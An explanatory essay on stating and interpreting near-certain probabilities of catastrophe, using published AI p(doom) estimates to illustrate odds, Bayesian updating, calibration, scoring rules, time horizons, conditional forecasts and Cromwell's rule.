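# How to state and read near-certain probabilities of catastrophe

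## What a near-certain probability of catastrophe says

A near-certain probability of catastrophe is a stated chance of about 95% or more, but less than 100%, that some disaster will happen. People make such forecasts about dams, banks, epidemics and wars, and a few researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made them about the survival of humanity. Most of the information in such a forecast is in the small chance it leaves that the disaster won't happen. That chance is easy to misread, because very different claims can be only a few percentage points apart.

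IBTimes UK's 2024 news story *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* gives an estimate by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy as 99% in its headline and 99.999999% in its text. The first figure leaves one chance in 100 that the disaster does not happen, and the second leaves one in 100 million, even though they differ by less than one percentage point and look like the short and long forms of one number.

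Yampolskiy was giving his p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, some people count only extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

### Credence and odds

The probability in such a statement is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief. Nobody has a record of past civilisations, some ruined by AI and some not, from which to calculate a rate. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer of the term, describes a p(doom) of 20% as a subjective probability, not a claim that doom has happened in 20% of comparable cases. Despite the word "doom", a speaker who gives a p(doom) also doesn't mean that disaster is inevitable. A person can put 99% on a catastrophe while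 thinking that people could still prevent it but almost certainly won't.

A credence is still more than a mood, because it commits its holder to some bets and not others. Someone whose credence is 99% should think it fair to stake 99 dollars against 1 dollar that the event will happen. At 99.999999% the fair stake is nearly 100 million dollars against the same 1 dollar. These ratios are the odds, the probability for an event divided by the probability against it:

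$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Odds get unwieldy near certainty, so it helps to take their logarithm. Ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds gives the log odds in decibels, the kind of unit engineers use for loudness.

| Probability | Chance left over | Odds for the event | Log odds (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 20 |
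| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 30 |
| 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million | about 100 million to 1 | 80 |

The odds for the two figures in the news story differ by a factor of about a million, or 60 decibels. On this scale, 99% is much closer to a coin toss (20 decibels away) than to 99.999999%.

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* records the host introducing Yampolskiy's estimate in 2024 as "99.99 and many more nines percent". In conversation, "many more nines" comes across as emphasis, but taken literally, each further nine near the top of the scale multiplies the odds by about ten and adds about ten decibels. Axios gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, or about 40 decibels, while other versions of his estimate in the press are equivalent to about 20 and 80 decibels.

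Some differences between near-certain probabilities look similar on the page but matter far less than others. DT Next's *DoomsdAI* opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that studies AI risk, telling a reporter that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing the reporter. That is odds of 199 to 1, or 23 decibels. The odds double from 99% to 99.5%, but grow about 500,000-fold from 99.5% to 99.999999%.

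### How evidence moves the odds

Odds are also the easiest form in which to see how much evidence a near-certain probability requires. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, is a single multiplication when written in odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an engineer gives an old dam a 20% chance of failing within the year, which is odds of 1 to 4. An inspector then finds muddy water seeping from its base. If inspectors find such seepage 12 times as often at dams that fail within a year as at dams that don't, the likelihood ratio is 12. Multiplying the odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, so the engineer's credence rises from 20% to 75%. In decibels, the multiplication becomes addition, and −6.0 plus 10.8 makes 4.8.

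Twelvefold evidence is fairly strong, but it leaves the engineer well short of near-certainty. Going from even odds to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of 99, or roughly two pieces of tenfold evidence. Going from 99% to 99.999999% takes about six more. The pieces must also be independent, meaning that each is still ten times more probable under the hypothesis after taking the others into account, so two newspaper reports of the same inspection count as one piece.

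The rule also applies to reassuring evidence, which affects the two figures differently. Suppose a discovery is a million times more probable if the catastrophe is not coming than if it is. A person who started at 99% should now put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000, while a person who started at 99.999999% should drop only to 99%. *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an entry on Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations, points out that at exactly 100% the odds are infinite, so no finite likelihood ratio could lower them.

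For many immediate decisions, the difference between 99% and 99.999999% doesn't matter. A mayor deciding today whether to evacuate the valley below the dam should do the same in either case. But a speaker who gives the higher figure is claiming to have much stronger evidence already, and is committed to hardly changing that estimate in response to new evidence.

### Grading a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Anyone can check it once the outcomes are known. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 99% to each of 200 events, about two should fail to happen. If ten fail to happen, the events a forecaster called 99% likely have happened only 95% of the time.

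Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and checking it requires a set large enough to contain some failures. At 99%, a few hundred forecasts are enough. At 99.999999%, a calibrated forecaster would be wrong about once in 100 million forecasts, and making that many would take more than 2,700 years at 100 a day. No human track record can confirm such a figure directly, though a single failure would be strong evidence against it.

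Calibration is also an incomplete measure of skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Scoring rules grade each forecast against its outcome, so a forecaster does better by moving towards 0% or 100% when the evidence warrants it. Two of these rules are in common use.

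The log score depends only on *q*, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Written as a penalty, so that lower is better, it is:

$$L = -\ln q$$

Suppose an analyst gives a bank a 99% chance of collapsing by June, and the bank survives. The analyst had given survival a 1% chance, so the logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the bank had collapsed, the penalty would have been about 0.01.

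The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

The analyst's failed forecast gets (0.99 − 0)², or 0.98. Had the bank collapsed, the score would have been 0.0001.

If the analyst says 99.999999% instead of 99% and the bank again survives, the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 18.4. At 100%, it would be infinite. The Brier score rises only from 0.98 to just under 1.00, its worst possible value, so it barely distinguishes between wrong forecasts that are close to certainty.

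Both rules reward honesty on average. For the Brier score the algebra takes one line. If the forecaster's real credence is *c* and the stated probability is *p*, the penalty that the forecaster should expect is

$$c(1-p)^2 + (1-c)p^2 = c(1-c) + (p-c)^2$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *c*. The last term is the expected cost of misstating. For an analyst who believes 99% and says 99.999999%, it comes to 0.0001, on top of an unavoidable 0.0099, so the exaggeration makes the expected score about 1% worse. Under the log score the same exaggeration more than triples the expected penalty, from 0.056 to 0.184. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's extra nines deserve belief.

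### Confidence in the probability

The scores take no account of how firmly the forecaster held the stated number. A person can give two events the same probability but be less confident in one of those probabilities, in which case new evidence would move it further. Suppose someone has tossed one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, while nobody has tossed a second, bent coin. A sensible person might give heads a 50% probability for both. Then each coin comes up heads ten times in a row. If the person began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, their probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 50.5% for the first coin and about 92% for the bent one.

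The number of decimal places in a probability doesn't show how firm the estimate is. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reported an estimate of 17.42%, up from 3.38% just over a year earlier, a sixfold rise in odds. Both numbers have two decimal places, but the earlier one evidently wasn't firm to even one significant figure. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers whose work underlies modern AI, has put the chance of doom at between 10% and 20%. Axios reported that he also told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". These views are consistent, because Hinton is offering a best guess and adding that it rests on little evidence.

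The closer a probability of catastrophe is to 100%, the harder it is to hold while doubting the reasoning behind it, because that doubt has to lower the probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the whole argument for a catastrophe is mistaken, and thinks the catastrophe would have a 50% chance of happening in that case. Even if the argument, when sound, made the catastrophe certain, the forecaster's probability could be no higher than 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%, or 95%. It makes sense to say "50%, but I'm really not sure", but someone who says "99.999999%, but I'm really not sure" has probably left that doubt out of the calculation.

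### The speaker's tasks and the reader's

A speaker reporting a near-certain probability first has to define the event. When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy all human civilisation, Yampolskiy replied "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman settled on 100 years. Without a timeframe, the question had no definite answer. Next, the speaker has to check whether the evidence and argument can support an estimate of 20 decibels (odds of 100 to 1), let alone 80 (100 million to 1). Finally, the speaker has to choose a form: a percentage, odds, a phrase such as "almost certain", or some mixture. The form affects how accurately the estimate is repeated. Anyone who read only the IBTimes UK headline saw odds a million times lower than those in the article.

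The reader first has to work out what the speaker meant, often from a report that leaves out much of it. IBTimes UK applied the 99.999999% figure to an "existential threat", which in its account includes AI taking control of humanity. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* applied the same figure to humanity "being wiped out". If people survived under the control of machines, the first forecast would have come true but the second would not.

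A probability of catastrophe can come from a measurement, a model, an argument or a hunch, and the closer it is to 100%, the more readers need to find out which. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, take such a figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no established field has a record of predicting one. The objection doesn't show that the figure is wrong, but it does mean that readers can't infer what a figure is based on from the speaker's job title.

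To decide what to do, the reader needs to know both the probability of catastrophe and how much each possible action would help. A 99% chance that a dam will fail is a reason to drain the reservoir if draining it would cut the chance to 5%, but a reason to evacuate the valley if draining would make no difference.

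## Naming the event, the deadline and the condition

A forecaster can reach 99% from fairly ordinary beliefs by leaving the event vague, setting a distant deadline or not stating the assumptions. Published estimates for AI differ in all three respects, so Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a note advising caution in comparing them directly.

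### The event

"AI catastrophe" can mean human extinction, the death of at least a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people), a permanent loss of human control, or a "really bad" outcome. When one event includes another, the wider event must be at least as probable. Extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so it cannot be more probable than the death of at least a tenth. A "really bad" outcome includes everything else on the list and more, so its probability can most easily approach 100%.

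One person can give very different probabilities for these events. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives two estimates that the AI researcher Paul Christiano made in 2023. He put 20% on most humans dying within 10 years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. At least 26 of the 46 percentage points must come from futures in which most people survive the decade. A journalist could report either number as Christiano's p(doom), and a reader who took 46% as the chance of mass death would be more than doubling his estimate.

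Yampolskiy's figure, which is nearer the top of the scale, has the same problem. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he listed several bad futures: everyone is dead, everyone wishes they were dead, people lose their sense of purpose because machines do all the jobs, or people live safely but without control, "like animals in a zoo". Fridman suggested that most undesirable futures wouldn't involve death, and asked whether Yampolskiy's main concern was literally extinction. Yampolskiy replied, "I think about a lot of things." His estimate was for the destruction of civilisation, and it's hard to tell whether that would include a future where people live safely but without control.

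Labels such as "extremely bad" can also refer to different events. A 2022 survey of AI researchers gave extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, but in a 2011 interview with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, the interviewer used "negative" for extinction and "extremely negative" for human suffering. Legg answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely. So he gave up to 50% to an extremely bad outcome in the survey's sense, and much less to an extremely negative one in the interviewer's.

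Even "extinction" needs a threshold. One forecasting tournament counted any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The common phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" has no threshold, and Benthall (2026) asks in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what could be similarly bad.

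A weak definition can also raise a probability, because it makes the event easier to bring about. More than 1,300 users of the forecasting website Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agree with the 96%, but only because the question defines parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think this definition is too weak for the forecast to matter much for policy.

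### The deadline

Small risks add up if people take them often enough. In his Cold War essay *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman imagines someone playing Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chambered revolver. The chance of dying in the first month is about 5%, but a player who never stops will almost surely die.

The arithmetic is easiest to do backwards, from the chance of surviving. Let *h* be the risk of catastrophe in any one year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years is 1 − *h* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

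$$P = 1 - (1-h)^n$$

| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.999999% |

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and someone who puts it at 99.3% within 500 years may hold exactly the same belief, though only the second sounds alarmist.

The formula also runs the other way, from a total to a yearly rate:

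$$h = 1 - (1-P)^{1/n}$$

FloodSmart's *What's Your Flood Risk?*, a US government page for homeowners, gives homes in high-risk areas a 1 in 4 chance of flooding at least once over a 30-year mortgage, or about 1% a year. Over the 100 years that Fridman allowed Yampolskiy, a constant yearly risk of 4.5% gives a total risk of 99%, and a yearly risk of about 17% gives 99.999999%. A less than fourfold difference in yearly risk therefore produces a millionfold difference in the odds over the century. Much of either total could be due to the length of the period. Business Insider's report on the interview mentioned the hundred years in the text but not in the headline.

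Converting a forecast to a yearly rate is a quick way to test whether it is plausible. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". If Snow meant 99%, the risk had to be about 37% a year. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half, so Snow's forecast implies roughly one such crisis every year. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman uses similar reasoning to rule out a risk of 1% a day as too high, because war would then be almost certain within a year (97%). He also rules out one in a million a year as too low, because deterrence could then last about a million years, which he finds far too optimistic given the near misses on record.

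The formula fails when the yearly risk changes, and people often change it. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), by the political scientist Joseph Nye, argues that nuclear risk is more like loaded dice than coin tosses, since one result can alter the odds of the next. War was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. Nye also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of what it was the year before, the total for all time is only about 5%:

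$$0.01 + 0.008 + 0.0064 + \dots = \frac{0.01}{1-0.8} = 0.05$$

The simple sum slightly overstates the total, which is closer to 4.9%. So a risk that never reaches zero needn't add up to near-certainty if it keeps shrinking fast enough.

The formula also fails when the forecaster is unsure of the rate, even if the rate itself is constant. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, but the total risk over 500 years is about 50%, because there's a 50% chance that the catastrophe never happens. Compounding the average would give 99.3%. That calculation treats the years as independent, but for the forecaster they aren't, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the risk is zero.

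A constant rate is probably a poor assumption for AI. Most of these forecasts concern systems that don't exist yet, and the danger may be concentrated in the years just after someone builds them. Christiano's 20% covers the 10 years after that point, so it can't be turned into a probability for, say, 2040 without also forecasting when the systems will be built.

### The condition

A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if some stated thing happens first. To get an overall probability from it, a forecaster also needs the chance that the condition comes true and the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. Suppose someone puts 95% on catastrophe if anybody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything. The same person puts 40% on somebody building it by 2050, and 1% on catastrophe if nobody does. The overall figure is

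$$0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.01 \times 0.60 = 0.386$$

or about 39%. This forecaster is nearly certain about what superintelligence would do, but still thinks that catastrophe is less likely than not. If the chance of somebody building it were 90%, the total would be about 86%.

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a conditional claim. The full version, quoted in Lawfare, adds that the builders are using "anything remotely like current techniques" and "the present understanding of AI". A reader could accept all of this and still expect humanity to survive, either because nobody will build superintelligence or because people will understand AI much better by the time they do. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that "the situation is not hopeless", according to Ethics Unwrapped, a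 University of Texas website. Soares stated the conditions missing from the title when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky included a similar one, "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", in TIME in 2023.

Yudkowsky gave a reporter a 99.5% probability of catastrophe without attaching a condition. Someone who puts the probability at 1% in a world without superintelligence can reach 99.5% overall only by being more than 99% sure that somebody will build it, and in the dangerous way. Much of such an estimate is a forecast of what companies and governments will do, which calls for different evidence than a claim about how AI works.

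Yampolskiy's estimate may be conditional as well. Fridman's question more or less assumed that superintelligent AI will exist. Yampolskiy himself said that he sees no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and that the only way to win was not to play. A headline that gives a 99.9% chance of AI wiping out humanity omits that condition.

#### Cannot and will not

Two people can agree on the overall probability of catastrophe but disagree about whether anyone can reduce it. Suppose Ann puts it at 96% whether or not governments agree to halt AI development, because she thinks a halt would fail. Ben thinks a halt would cut the risk from 99% to 5%, but gives governments only a 3% chance of agreeing to one. His overall probability is therefore also about 96% (0.97 × 99% + 0.03 × 5%). Although their overall figures match, Ben has a very strong reason to campaign for a halt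 and Ann has none.

In a footnote on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares object to giving a single p(doom) because it hides the difference between believing that the world mostly can't prevent catastrophe and believing that it can but won't. They'd prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. Yudkowsky's public statements have sometimes blurred the two beliefs. In 2022, Lawfare reports, he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". A reader could easily take this to mean that trying would be useless, even though not trying is a choice.

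### Forecasts that change the outcome

The footnote also warns that stating high probabilities could help bring about the disaster. If most pessimists think people could prevent it but won't, while everyone who hears them assumes prevention is impossible, nobody will try to prevent it and it will happen. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition, in which a false belief about a situation leads to new behaviour that makes the belief come true. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it if enough depositors withdraw their money.

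According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, a forecast can help bring about what it predicts only if people see it, take it as informed, and change their behaviour in a way that makes the outcome more likely. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, suggests that a gloomy forecast could do this by causing panic, short-sighted grabs for resources or resignation. For AI, this danger is so far a conjecture, and the same forecasts could just as well alarm people into trying to prevent a catastrophe.

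In that case the warning prevents what it predicts, which is usually what someone forecasting a catastrophe wants. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) calls this a "self-destructive forecast" and gives Britain's 1970 election as an example. Polls pointed to an easy Labour win, some supporters didn't bother to vote, and Labour lost. The polls may also have been wrong from the start, and one election isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

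*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives simple models of both effects. Let *p* be the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast, and *f* the published forecast. In the self-fulfilling model, publication moves the probability some fraction *α* of the way towards the forecast:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)p$$

If *p* is 60%, *α* is a half and the forecaster announces 99%, the new probability is 79.5%. In the self-defeating model, a forecast near 0% or 100% pushes the probability back towards 50%:

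$$p_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}w + (1-w)p, \qquad w = 4(f-0.5)^2$$

If *p* is 99% and the forecaster truthfully announces 99%, *w* is 0.96. Once people hear the announcement, the probability falls to 52%, so the forecast is no longer accurate.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the problem, describes an argument that, in principle, some forecast will still be true after publication, as long as the outcome's probability responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In the self-defeating example, that forecast is about 81%, because announcing 81% makes the probability 81%. In practice, nobody knows the formula for how the world would respond to a warning about AI, and there's no reason the response should stop at 50%.

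A more practical remedy is to forecast what will happen without a response, and to say so. *Save 2050* recommends wording such as "if no action is taken, then ...". A forecaster might write: "If no government restricts the development of superintelligence before 2035, I put 95% on AI killing most people by 2060. If the major powers agree to a halt by then and enforce it, I put 10%. I give such a halt a 20% chance, so my overall figure is 78%." Readers can then see the event, the deadline and how much the forecaster thinks a halt would help. (For simplicity, the example ignores weaker restrictions, which would need a probability of their own.)

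"No action" also needs a definition. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that the baseline is clear for an asteroid, which will hit or miss if people do nothing, and fairly clear for climate change. It's much less clear for AI, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. "No legal restrictions beyond those in force today" is therefore a better condition than "no action".

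If the catastrophe doesn't happen, forecasters still need to find out why. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two reasons why the risk from climate change now looks lower than it did. People cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the danger. Scientists also narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which showed that the worst cases had always been less likely than they seemed. A forecaster can credit a warning with preventing a disaster only if people acted on it and there's good reason to think the disaster would have happened otherwise.

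## Why not to state zero or one

Even a forecaster who has settled the event, the deadline and the condition should avoid giving a probability of zero or 100%. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in August 1650. Cromwell wanted the Church to drop its support for Charles II, and asked its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, gives the rule as it appears in one of Lindley's books: nothing should get a probability of 1 unless logic shows it to be true, or 0 unless logic shows it to be false.

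Giving a catastrophe a probability of 100% is the same as giving its absence a probability of zero, so any argument against stating either number also applies to the other.

### A zero never moves

In terms of probabilities instead of odds, Bayes' rule for a hypothesis *H* and new evidence *E* is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If *P*(*H*) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence, provided the evidence had some chance of turning up. If *P*(*H*) is 1, the opposite of *H* has probability zero and stays there, so *H* stays at 1. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley 1980) derives Cromwell's rule this way. The argument also assumes that reasonable people revise their credences by Bayes' rule and that, on any question of fact, some possible evidence would change their minds. Together these assumptions rule out starting from zero.

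Lindley's best-known example is the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He advised giving it a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because someone who gives it zero could not be persuaded even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. That person would have to prefer another explanation, such as a hoax, however many astronauts came back.

Evidence can raise a probability of one in a million, but not a probability of zero. The mathematician John D. Cook borrows an example in which a drunk man says he can predict coin tosses and then calls ten in a row correctly. Ten correct calls are 1,024 times more probable if the man can predict the tosses than if he is guessing, so a listener who first gave his claim one chance in a million should now give it about 0.1%. After 20 correct calls the probability is 51%, and after 30 it is 99.9%, although a sensible listener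 would suspect a trick coin well before then. A listener who starts at zero is still at zero after 30,000 correct calls.

Lindley also thought the rule was necessary for settling disagreements. If two scientists both give some probability to every possibility, enough data will eventually bring them together, but no experiment can do that if one of them is certain. Good news could bring someone who puts AI catastrophe at 90% down to 5%, while someone with the seemingly similar estimate of 100% would have to explain all of it away.

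A model can also assign a probability of zero without anyone stating it. Lindley imagines a scientist who treats a long sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still puts the chance that the next digit is a one at 50%, because the model gives a biased coin no probability. Allowing for every possible bias fixes this, but the improved model still gives each digit about 50% when ones and zeros strictly alternate. Lindley's practical advice is to use a simple model, give it a probability near one, and be ready to abandon it when the data look strange. So a forecaster who announces 97% can still break Cromwell's rule if the model behind that number leaves out the possibility that governments halt AI development.

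The philosopher Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out a gap in the argument from learning. If the evidence had a probability of zero, the formula divides zero by zero, which is undefined. Some theories, including one by Karl Popper, treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from this formula, so evidence that had probability zero can raise a hypothesis from zero to any level. But this is little help to someone who is certain of an AI catastrophe, because the news that ought to change that person's mind, such as a reliable method of controlling advanced AI, had some chance of arriving.

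### Certainty takes infinite evidence

The odds at 100% are infinite, so no finite collection of evidence with finite likelihood ratios can raise a probability to 100%, whether it starts at 50% or at 99.999999%. According to Arbital, people who weren't infinitely certain of something before they were born won't become so by making observations. A person who states 100% must either have started at 100% or have found evidence with an infinite likelihood ratio.

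An infinite likelihood ratio means that the evidence would have been impossible if the hypothesis were false. Sighting a black swan is strong but finite evidence against the claim that all swans are white, because bad light or paint could make a white swan look black. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that it is "never absolutely impossible to gather a certain bit of data", whatever the truth is. If he is right, evidence can seem infinitely strong only to someone who is already certain that no error or trick produced it.

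Some people think direct experience can justify a probability of zero or one. Someone looking at a die that shows a three, for example, may feel entitled to be completely sure that it isn't showing a four. Forecasters of catastrophe can't justify certainty this way, because they haven't seen the outcome.

### The price of a failed certainty

The log score's infinite penalty for a failed 100% matters even before anyone knows the outcome. For a forecaster with credence *c* who states *p*, the expected penalty is

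$$-c\ln p-(1-c)\ln(1-p)$$

If *c* is 99.999999% and the forecaster states that figure, the average penalty is about 0.0000002. If the forecaster rounds up to 100%, the average penalty is infinite, because even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty makes the average infinite.

This harsh rule makes sense because the log penalties for a series of forecasts add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. A forecaster with one failed certainty gave that series zero probability, and no number of good forecasts can make up for that. The drawback is that the score can't distinguish one failed certainty from 50.

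The argument depends on using the log score. Lindley describes how the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a quadratic penalty, the same as the Brier score, to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability. Under that penalty, a forecaster who rounds 99.999999% up to 100% raises their expected penalty by only 0.0000000000000001, so only the log score gives a strong reason not to round up.

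Neither score gives any such reason to a forecaster who has no doubt at all. That person expects no penalty for saying 100%, however bad the result would be if the forecast failed. The scoring argument therefore works against rounding up, which is probably the commoner fault, but it can't talk anyone out of real certainty. (Scores also affect what forecasters choose to report, for better and worse.)

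### Bets that can lose and cannot win

In 1955 John Kemeny and Abner Shimony each published a version of an argument from betting. It extends a standard defence of the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person regards as fair one by one, but which together guarantee a loss. People whose credences obey the rules of probability can't fall into one. Kemeny and Shimony wanted a higher standard, strict coherence, which also rules out bets that might lose and couldn't possibly win. Easwaran sets out the argument for a credence of zero. For certainty, it runs:

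1. A rational person regards a bet as fair, to buy or to sell, when its price is the payout multiplied by their credence.
2. A rational person does not regard a bet as fair if it could lose and could not win.
3. For someone with a credence of 100%, the fair price of a bet that pays $1 is $1. If the claim is true, the buyer gets the dollar back. If it is false, the buyer loses it.
4. So a rational person does not have a credence of 100% in anything that could be false.

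Kemeny showed that, in a simple language with a finite number of sentences, strict coherence requires a probability above zero for every complete description of the world that the language allows. These probabilities must add up to 1.

A person can break this requirement without ever stating a zero. Richard Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) describes someone who is equally confident that tomorrow will be rainy and that it will be both rainy and hot, which leaves no probability for cold rain. Say both credences are 50%. This person will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. On a hot, rainy day the two payouts cancel, and on a dry day neither bet pays. On a cold, rainy day the person pays out £10 and gets nothing back.

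A forecaster makes the same mistake by giving 99% to AI taking control of humanity and also 99% to AI taking control and killing everyone. The two figures leave no chance that people survive under AI control. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, but the bets serve only to show what the two numbers imply.

Easwaran rejects the first premise. He argues that a rational person should take a bet priced better than fair, but that at exactly the fair price, taking and declining the bet have equal expected value, so another consideration can decide. Someone with a credence of 100% can therefore turn down the $1 bet because it might lose money and can't make any. The ordinary Dutch book argument survives this objection because the loss there is guaranteed, so a bookmaker can improve each price slightly and still leave the person worse off overall. But lowering the price of the $1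 bet to 99 cents gives the buyer a chance to gain a cent, which removes the reason for turning it down.

His reply is logically valid, so the betting argument doesn't prove that 100% is irrational. But someone who states 100% and refuses the bet because it might lose is considering a possibility that the forecast leaves out, and the audience would want to know about it.

### Does the rule apply to logic?

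Cromwell's rule exempts statements that are logically true or false. Lindley's example is the millionth digit of π, which a long and accurate calculation can establish with a probability of 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and argues that 0 and 1 are not probabilities at all, so even a statement such as "53 is a prime number" cannot have a probability of 1.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that probabilities, odds and log odds are interchangeable ways of writing the same credence. In log odds, 0 and 1 become minus infinity and plus infinity. Infinity isn't an integer, even though a person can count upwards forever, and he suggests treating certainty the same way, as a limit that credences can approach but not reach. The philosopher David Christensen, also quoted by Greco, gives a more down-to-earth reason for doubt about logic. Someone who has never made a mistake balancing a chequebook still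 can't be sure such mistakes are impossible, and so can't be absolutely certain of any particular sum.

The main objection is that probability theory needs a sure event. If rain tomorrow has a probability of 40% and no rain has 60%, the addition rule gives "rain or no rain" a probability of 100%. Without that total, a forecaster couldn't split the future into cases and combine them, as in the 39% estimate built from a world with superintelligence and a world without it. Yudkowsky accepts that mathematicians would have to find new proofs for theorems that rely on such totals. He also notes that a real die might land on its edge, or a meteor might hit it. But adding "anything else" to the list of outcomes produces a sure event again.

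Converting to log odds also doesn't settle whether zero and one are probabilities. The formula for odds divides by zero at a probability of 1, which shows only that the log-odds scale leaves out the endpoints.

"0 and 1 are not probabilities" is sound advice to people, though as mathematics it would need a replacement theory that Yudkowsky hasn't supplied. "Rain or no rain" gets 100% within a calculation, but "I have done this calculation correctly" is a claim of fact, so Cromwell's rule applies to it. In C. P. Snow's "mathematical certainty" of nuclear war, only the compounding of a yearly risk could be mathematical. The size of that risk and the assumption that it would stay constant were claims about the world. Even the compounding never reaches 100% in a finite number of years unless the risk in one of them is already 100%.

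### Darts and endless runs of heads

Philosophers usually discuss a general form of the rule called regularity, which requires every possible proposition to have a probability above zero. Matthew Parker lists more than a dozen works in its favour, starting with Rudolf Carnap in 1950. But "possible" has several meanings. In his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, Alan Hájek objects to using logical possibility. "Clinton is the number 17" is logically possible, yet a rational person can surely give it zero probability. The rules of probability aren't truths of logic either, so this version would require people to give some probability to those rules being false.

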